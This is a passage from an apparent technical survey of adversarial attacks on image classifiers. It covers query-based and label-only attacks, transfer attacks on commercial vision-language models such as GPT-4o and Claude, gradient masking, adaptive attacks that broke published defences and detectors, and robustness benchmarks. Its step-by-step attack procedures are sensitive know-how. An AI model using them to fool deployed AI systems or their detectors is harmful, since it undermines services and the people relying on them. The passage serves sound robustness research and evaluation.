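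A single estimate from n random directions in d dimensions has a cosine similarity to the true gradient of only about √(n/d), or 0.02 for 100 directions on Inception v3. But each estimate takes only 200 queries, so the attacker can take about 2,700 steps with the queries needed to compute one full gradient one input value at a time. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05, NES got 99.2% of pictures classified as a randomly chosen class, using a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed for one full gradient.

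Uesato and colleagues used a similar method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which makes every entry of the random direction either 1 or −1. They thought the choice between such methods mattered relatively little. They used SPSA to attack defences that hide gradients even from someone with full access. For example, one defence compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it, a step that has no useful gradient. The defence's accuracy on ImageNet was 15% under a transfer attack but 0% under SPSA, both with a budget of 2/255.

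Measuring the loss a finite distance from the current input can reveal a direction that the exact gradient misses. SPSA measures the loss this way, but it gained little from doing so against a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under a gradient-based attack, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, stopped estimating gradients altogether. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if the target's score improves, and otherwise discards it. The l-infinity version works as follows:

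1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, at random.
2. Choose a square patch at a random position.
3. For each colour, set the whole patch to either the original values plus ε or the original values minus ε, then clip to the valid pixel range.
4. Query the network. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next best class.
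5. Repeat with smaller squares over time, and stop when the network misclassifies the image.

Every value in the perturbation stays at the maximum allowed size, except where the pixel range prevents it. The perturbation is therefore dense throughout the attack, although each update changes only one square. For a 224 × 224 image, the squares shrink from about 50 pixels a side to 3.

The attack uses squares because each filter in a convolutional network combines the pixels in a small square window, and among shapes of a given area, a square fully covers the most windows. In a test on ResNet-50, changing randomly scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Using squares with one sign per colour cut this to 73.

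These results are for untargeted attacks on ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Bandits and SignHunter are earlier attacks that also use scores.

| Network | Bandits, mean queries | SignHunter, mean queries | Square Attack, mean queries | Square Attack, median queries | Square Attack, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 957 | 471 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
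| ResNet-50 | 727 | 129 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 394 | 95 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These networks were easy to fool because they had ordinary training and the budget was almost 13 brightness steps, which partly explains the low numbers.

Under an l2 limit, changing one patch leaves less room to change the others. The l2 version therefore picks two windows and erases the perturbation in one so that it can make a larger change in the other. With an l2 limit of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images for Inception v3 and on less than 1% for the other two networks.

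Because Square Attack needs no gradients, it can also find adversarial examples that PGD misses. On an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks, PGD with 100 restarts reduced robust accuracy to 59.8% at an l2 budget of 2, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%. Square Attack later became part of the AutoAttack test suite.

### Finding the boundary from labels alone

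A label gives much less information than a score, because it usually stays the same when the image changes slightly. It becomes informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip it. Attacks that use only labels therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective attack of this kind for large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack later adapted it to use gradients. The Boundary Attack works in l2:

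1. Start from random noise that the target puts in a wrong class. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the chosen class.
2. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. If the image is still adversarial, take a small step towards the original. Keep the new image only if it remains adversarial.
4. Adjust the step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image adversarial, so a much lower share means that the steps are too long.
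5. Stop when the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

Given enough queries, the Boundary Attack found adversarial images about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. Converted to l2 lengths, its median distance on a CIFAR-10 network was 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ResNet-50, the medians were about 0.12 for the Boundary Attack and 0.18 for Carlini–Wagner. But the Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes.

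Defensive distillation gave little protection because the attack doesn't use the gradients that distillation masks. On MNIST, distillation increased the median l2 distance by only about 8%. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations had a root-mean-square change of 8 to 25 brightness steps, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures.

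The Boundary Attack wastes many queries because it learns little from a rejected step. HopSkipJump uses both outcomes to estimate which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe this loop:

1. Start from a misclassified image, such as the original blended with enough random noise.
2. Use a binary search between this image and the original to find a point just on the adversarial side of the boundary.
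3. Add about 100 small random changes to that point, one at a time, and query the label for each.
4. Average the random directions, counting those that stay adversarial as positive and the others as negative. The result points approximately straight away from the boundary, into the adversarial region.
5. Step in that direction, halving the step until the image is adversarial. Then return to the binary search.

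Step 5 moves away from the boundary so that the next search can reach it at a point closer to the original. The number of random changes in step 3 grows each round, which makes the estimated direction more accurate. The l-infinity version steps along the signs of the estimate and replaces the straight-line search with clipping to a smaller and smaller box around the original.

The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and an ImageNet ResNet-50.

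| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. After 20,000 queries per image on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was 10.95 when the target class was chosen at random, 13 times the distance for untargeted attacks.

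*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by testing two directions at the same distance from the original, instead of locating exactly where each one crosses the boundary. If only one of them fools the target, that direction is better.

### How much are scores worth?

The original tests had different goals, so their query counts don't form a simple ranking:

| Attack | What it sees | Goal on ImageNet | Queries per image | Result |
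|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Untargeted, small l2 | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% success, mean distance 1.20 |
| NES | Scores | Targeted, l-infinity 0.05 | Median 11,550 | 99.2% success |
| NES, adapted | Label | Targeted, l-infinity 0.05 | Median 2.7 million | 90% success |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted, l-infinity 0.05 | Median 24 | 99.7% success |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted, small l2 | Mean 1.2 million | Median distance about 0.12 |
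| HopSkipJump | Label | Untargeted, small l2 | 20,000 | Median distance 0.84 |

(The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump figures are for ResNet-50, and the others are for Inception v3.)

The two NES rows show most directly how much scores help, because the network, goal and budget are the same. The adapted version has no scores, so it instead adds random noise to the image many times and counts how often the target class ranks first. It took over 200 times as many queries as the version with scores.

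A rough comparison of Square Attack and HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 gives a similar result. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries at an l-infinity budget of 0.05, while HopSkipJump's median distance was still 0.057 after 1,000 queries. Part of this gap arises because HopSkipJump looks for the smallest change, while Square Attack stops at its first success within the budget.

Hiding scores therefore makes a service harder to attack but doesn't prevent attacks. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that a service can also limit the rate of queries or look for long series of nearly identical pictures. Neither measure stops a transfer attack, which may send the target only one picture.

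### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer in free text, so attackers have no fixed list of class scores to query. Recent attacks on commercial models therefore rely mainly on transfer. A common substitute for the target is CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to build a universal, targeted perturbation with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Its results depend heavily on what counts as success:

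| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 80% | 64% | 54% |
| Reply gave the target class | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Reply gave the true class | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The overall rate also counts replies that gave neither class. GPT-4o gave the class the attacker wanted only 16% of the time. It labelled 24% of the pictures as attacks, and GPT-4 labelled 10%.

GPT-4o resisted this attack best, but *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. That attack concentrates on fine local details instead of matching the whole picture. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the attacks and success criteria differ, but GPT-4o's resistance to the first attack didn't extend to the second.

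The same work found that models designed to reason at length were no more robust than their ordinary counterparts, and sometimes less so. The tests included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. A likely reason is that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the same vision component has misread the picture.

Ensembles and diverse input still help against commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer is less effective on commercial models than on open ones, because commercial models differ more from the substitutes. It therefore added both techniques to every attack it compared. On GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, its own attack had a higher success rate than earlier ones and made the model's text match the original picture less closely.

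Small open models also vary widely in their resistance. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) used targeted attacks to make a model treat one picture as another, unrelated one. The attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or this attack may be poorly suited to it, as the first attack on GPT-4o apparently was to that model.

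## When a failed attack is evidence of robustness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak network, and many published tests did not meet that standard. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, and attributes this in large part to the difficulty of testing.

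### Gradient masking and its symptoms

The most common reason for a misleading failure is gradient masking, where useless gradients hide adversarial examples. It can arise by accident during training, as it did with defensive distillation and with networks trained on single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and describe three kinds:

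- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random, so a single gradient is a poor guide.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a network many times in a row, which makes the whole calculation extremely deep.

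They also list five symptoms of masking:

- Single-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Each symptom means that a search has missed an adversarial example it should have found. For example, the cross-entropy attack on one of the ballot networks failed on every image, even at a budget of 255/255.

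The absence of symptoms of gradient obfuscation proves much less. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of symptoms might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found that researchers had nonetheless commonly come to treat the list as a sufficient test. They argue that it can't be conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

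Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a clear recent example of the second symptom in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network samples a class for each picture, sometimes at random, and gets a reward if the class is correct. For a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 3 points. But adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled the new one. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes gradients smaller and less stable without removing the adversarial examples. They also report that combining it with adversarial training gave the best results against gradient-based, transfer and query attacks. The transfer and query results are more persuasive because those attacks don't use the target's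 gradients.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the original papers.

Their main tool was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defended network as it is, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image is close to the original. For these, the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged.

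Thermometer encoding needs a slightly different replacement. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the code the same, so the slope is zero. The attack replaces each sudden jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp.

An attack on a random defence averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. One defence resized each picture at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of these transformations and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over fresh random transformations reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

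The table covers the cases with a clear figure before and after:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of several image clean-up methods | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
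| PixelDefend, which moves pictures towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is worse than it looks, because adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy in the same test. The attack used during training was too weak to find good adversarial examples for the encoded network, so the network never learned to resist them. An earlier warning sign was that transferred adversarial examples had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, had left it at 80%.

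Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the two defences without obfuscated gradients, both of which used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

### Thirteen defences that had tried harder

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the 13 to cover a range of ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general, but they didn't drop any defence after seeing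 how it performed.

Tramèr and colleagues' clearest case is k-winners-take-all, a defence that masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, 10% of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss has many closely spaced jumps that the gradient doesn't capture. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the average slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this reduced the accuracy of a network that also had adversarial training from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack takes up to two million evaluations per image, but a defence that only increases the attacker's computation does not make the network more robust.

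Another defence added noise to the input and flagged it as adversarial if the logits changed unusually. It caught standard minimum-norm attacks because they stop just past the decision boundary, where a little noise changes the prediction. It caught standard PGD attacks because they go well past the boundary and produce abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make the altered image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence's reported detection rate was 71.4%, but it detected only 17% of these attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the matching objective over the noise, it detected none.

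A third defence, based on a model that generates images, was so random that it misclassified unaltered test digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

No single attack worked on all 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, they needed no new techniques, and their attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the work was choosing a loss whose highest values correspond to successful attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) suggests that their conclusion is somewhat too strong. It describes a program that searches, for each defence, through combinations of known attack components, which a person still has to supply. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and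 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard automatic test at the time, and it did about as well or better on the rest.

### Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale

AutoAttack takes the opposite approach and applies a fixed test that needs no tuning. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein blame ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss for many misleading results.

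Auto-PGD replaces the fixed step size with a schedule. The user chooses only the number of steps:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region.
2. At each step, combine 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one, then project back into the budget.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint.
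4. After halving, go back to the point with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 8/255, the first moves can be as large as 16 brightness levels. If the attack halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last moves are an eighth of a brightness level. The attack therefore explores widely at first and then refines the best point it has found.

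The second change is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write Z_y for the logit of the correct class, Z_j for the highest logit among the other classes, and Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest logits overall:

- DLR = −(Z_y − Z_j) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

The numerator of the DLR loss is the logit margin. If the logits are 6 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the others, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. If the network's designer multiplies every logit by 100, the predictions and the loss stay the same (−200/500 = −0.4), but the logit margin grows by a factor of 100 and cross-entropy becomes too small for the computer to represent. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR loss either. The loss needs at least three classes, so it wouldn't have helped with the two-class ballot networks.

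Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The table shows average robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The first row is the fixed-step version of PGD that did best most often.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

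The loss mattered more than the schedule. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR or logit margin loss lowered average accuracy under attack by about 4 to 5 points, while the automatic schedule lowered it by 1 to 2. DLR's advantage over the logit margin loss was mostly that its failures were less severe. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained for l2 robustness.

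### Re-testing published defences with AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- the boundary-following attack FAB, also aimed at nine classes
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries

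An image that resists every attack in the suite therefore goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic networks. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts. Nine tests of randomised defences also gave lower figures than reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

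Four of the networks show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. One is a CIFAR-10 defence that Pang and colleagues published in 2020.

| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
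| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point, as they should if each is close to the true accuracy under attack. On the third, changing the loss lowers accuracy from 89.5% to zero. On the fourth, FAB finds no adversarial examples at all, and Square Attack beats every gradient-based method, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all the networks, never falling more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest gap was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

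The last row also shows that any fixed suite of attacks can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.5%, but Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced a network with the same defence to 0.16% at nearly the same budget. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### What the leaderboard figures mean

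RobustBench tests over 120 networks with AutoAttack and treats adaptive attacks as complementary. It ranks the networks by the lowest robust accuracy reported under AutoAttack or any other attack. It excludes networks whose gradients are zero, since these tend to defeat standard attacks without being robust.

Robust accuracy has risen a good deal under this kind of testing. In Croce and Hein's 2020 test, the best CIFAR-10 networks had 59.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 in l-infinity and 72.9% at 0.5 in l2. The top l-infinity figure is 71.07% in a copy of the RobustBench table, from about 2024, that Carlini posted online. That network had 93.27% accuracy on unaltered images and was trained with 50 million extra synthetic images. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was much lower in the 2020 test, where the one network tried under each norm had 27.6% at 4/255 in l-infinity and 28.3% at 3 in l2. All of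 these figures are out of date.

Small differences between top entries need careful interpretation. In the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, one entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to a network that had 42.67% robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy rose to 44.78%. Auto-PGD with BPDA, adapted to the new operation, reduced it to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's accuracy, so the whole apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective.

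### Testing the attacks themselves

Because an attack's strength matters this much, attacks need tests too. The 2025 version of AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack gets at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Within that total, fixed-budget attacks run at ten different perturbation budgets to find the smallest one that works.

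The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any tested attack found for each image. Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the shortest known perturbations that fool it have lengths 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Robust accuracy under this combined "best attack" reaches zero at a budget of 1.1, so the comparison stops there. The area under the best attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget equals the average length, 0.6. An attack that finds no adversarial examples would leave accuracy at 100% up to 1.1, for an area of 1.1.

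Now suppose that another attack finds perturbations of length 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5. Counting the last as 1.1, the area is 0.7. Its score is the share of the possible reduction that it achieves:

- (1.1 − 0.7) / (1.1 − 0.6) = 0.8, or 80%

The final score is the average over all the networks. Its scale depends on the most robust image, which is a weakness. If we add a fifth image at distance 5, and both attacks find it, the second attack's score rises to about 95%, although it does no better on the first four. Two attacks can therefore both score in the nineties and still differ considerably on ordinary images.

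On CIFAR-10, some of the scores were:

| Attack | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | 92.9 | – |
| Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 97.5 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 92.2 | 97.6 |
| DeepFool | 40.6 | 46.8 |
| FGSM (gradient step in l2) | 37.9 | 62.9 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 30.9 | 32.0 |

FGSM used only about 60 of its 2,000 passes, so its low score is unsurprising. The 2016 basic iterative method scored 94.6 in l-infinity, three points below the best. Most of the improvement over FGSM seems to come from repeating the step, and later refinements add the last few points.

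The average can also hide an almost complete failure on one network. One of the five CIFAR-10 networks uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that masks gradients. In l2, one version of FAB averaged 94 on the other four networks and scored 1.2 on this one. Someone who tested this network with FAB alone would have concluded that it was very robust.

Different implementations of the same attack varied almost as much. The Brendel–Bethge attack came close to the best in Pintor and colleagues' comparison, but the implementation tested here found an adversarial example in l2 for only 38.3% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. This suggests a problem with the code or its set-up rather than the method. In l1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9 in its original implementation and about 26 in a popular software library, whose default of five starting points used up the attack's passes too soon.

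The largest gap is between two versions of Auto-PGD that use different losses. On ImageNet, the stronger version scored 97 in l-infinity and 95.9 in l2, while the original code scored 39.1 and 36.2. The stronger version used the DLR loss, and the original used cross-entropy, which can keep rising without any wrong class overtaking the correct one. This probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, since the original code scored 97.5 on CIFAR-10, and changing the loss made a difference of only about 5 points on average in Croce and Hein's tests. Separating the effect of the loss from other differences in the code would require changing only the loss within a single version.

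Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people should check an attack's code before relying on it. They note that the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so a faulty attack could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

### Rounding errors in the loss

Even correct code can give misleading results because computers store numbers with limited precision. The cross-entropy gradient pushes the correct class's logit down with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and pushes the other logits up in proportion to their own probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class leads by about 17 logits. This removes only the downward push, so the computed gradient points in a different direction from the true one. The whole gradient doesn't vanish until the lead reaches around 100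 logits, as with the ballot networks.

Yu and colleagues limit these errors by rescaling the logits so that the top class leads the second by a chosen value, t. If t is too large, 1 − p becomes so small that it is lost to rounding, and if t is too small, the whole gradient shrinks along with the logits. With only two classes, the useful part of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method set t = 1, which gives about 97% of that maximum. With more classes, the best t depends on the other logits, which leaves more room to improve on t = 1.

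Rescaling fixes only this numerical problem. It can't restore a gradient that a defence such as k-winners-take-all removes by design. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of defences that combine several networks.

### Proofs that no attack can succeed

A certified defence gives a lower bound on robustness by proving that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction. Randomised smoothing does this for l2 by classifying many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returning the most common class. If that class has a probability p above one half, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58, just over the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The guarantee applies to this voting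 procedure, not to the underlying network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample.

For l-infinity, bound propagation starts with the range each pixel can take and computes the range of every later value, layer by layer. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final range for the correct class's lead is entirely positive, no attack within the budget can work. These ranges are often too wide, because they combine extremes that can't occur together. A failed proof is therefore no more conclusive than a failed attack, and in 2020 provable methods were still well behind adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. But a proof and an attack together can settle most inputs. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's test, a proof covered 93.32% of the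 digits at a budget of 0.3 and AutoAttack left accuracy at 93.96%, so about 64 of the 10,000 test digits remained undecided.

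## How sparse attacks work and what their perturbations look like

A dense attack can change every pixel a little, so it mainly has to find the right direction for each one. A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, though by as much as the pixel range allows, so it also has to choose which ones to change. There are too many combinations to test them all, and the main sparse attacks differ in how they avoid doing so.

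### Why counting pixels makes the search harder

Under an l1, l2 or l-infinity limit, the set of allowed perturbations is convex, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A limit on the number of changed values makes the set non-convex. If an attacker can change only one value, then (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) are both allowed, but their midpoint, (0.3, 0.3), is not, because it changes both values. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) picture the allowed set for an image with three pixels. With one change allowed, the set is three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image, and with two changes it is three planes. An ordinary gradient step from a point on one of the lines almost always moves off all three lines.

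The count also has no useful gradient. Changing a value by 0.01 adds as much to the count as changing it by 0.9, so the slope is zero everywhere except at zero change, where the count jumps by 1. Gradient descent therefore can't use a penalty on the count to make a change smaller.

The number of possible pixel combinations grows very fast. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, which give about 9 trillion possible sets of five. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest number of changes needed is NP-hard. For a linear function the choice would be easy, since the attacker could calculate the most each pixel can add and choose the pixels that add the most. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed, so the best pair may not include the best single pixel.

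### Adding pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) starts with the original image and adds changed pixels until the network predicts a chosen class t. It is the sparse attack that defensive distillation seemed to stop. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe the main version for handwritten digits:

1. For every pixel, compute a, the rate at which the output for class t rises as the pixel gets brighter, and b, the sum of the same rates for all the other classes.
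2. For every pair of pixels, add up the two values of a and the two values of b. Keep only pairs with a positive total for a and a negative total for b.
3. Choose the pair with the largest product of the two totals, ignoring the sign, and turn both pixels fully white.
4. Repeat until the network predicts t or the number of changed pixels reaches a set maximum.

The attack uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither meets both conditions alone, but together they do, with a = 4.5 and b = −5.9. These rates must refer to logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so their rates would give b = −a, and the second condition would hold whenever the first did.

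JSMA made an MNIST network predict the chosen digit 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. It took less than a second per image.

JSMA never undoes a change, so an early mistake stays in the result. It also gives every class the same weight in b. Carlini and Wagner point out that the attack rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, even though the latter class has no chance of becoming the top prediction.

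The search over pairs of input values makes JSMA impractical for large images. On Inception v3, which has 268,203 input values, each step would take about 2³⁶ (some 70 billion) operations. Carlini and Wagner found that changing single values instead of pairs made the success rate fall dramatically. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) shows one such run on Inception v3, where the original class's probability was almost unchanged after more than 3,000 steps.

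### Removing pixels

Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with a dense adversarial example and removes the changes that matter least:

1. Run their l2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still allowed to change. At first, this means all of them.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective at the resulting adversarial example.
3. For each pixel, multiply the gradient by the change. The size of the product estimates how much that change helps.
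4. Return the pixel with the smallest product to its original value and keep it there from then on.
5. Repeat until the l2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

(The rule as printed picks the lowest signed product. Helpful changes have negative products here, so it would remove the most useful pixel.) Choosing which pixels to remove by the size of the change alone left about 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves most of the computation. The final set is minimal in that this procedure can't remove another pixel from it, but a different set might be smaller.

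On MNIST, this attack changed an average of 16 pixels to reach a random wrong digit, compared with 56 for JSMA. For the wrong digit that was hardest to reach, the averages were 33 and 180. Defensive distillation raised this attack's average for a random wrong digit only from 16 to 19.

It was also the first published attack to make ImageNet classifiers predict a chosen class by changing few pixels. The table compares it with Carlini and Wagner's two dense attacks on Inception v3. All three succeeded on every picture.

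| Wrong class | Pixels changed, l0 attack | Share of the 89,401 pixels | l2 length, l2 attack | Largest change, l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 48 | 0.05% | 0.32 | 0.004 (1.0 brightness step) |
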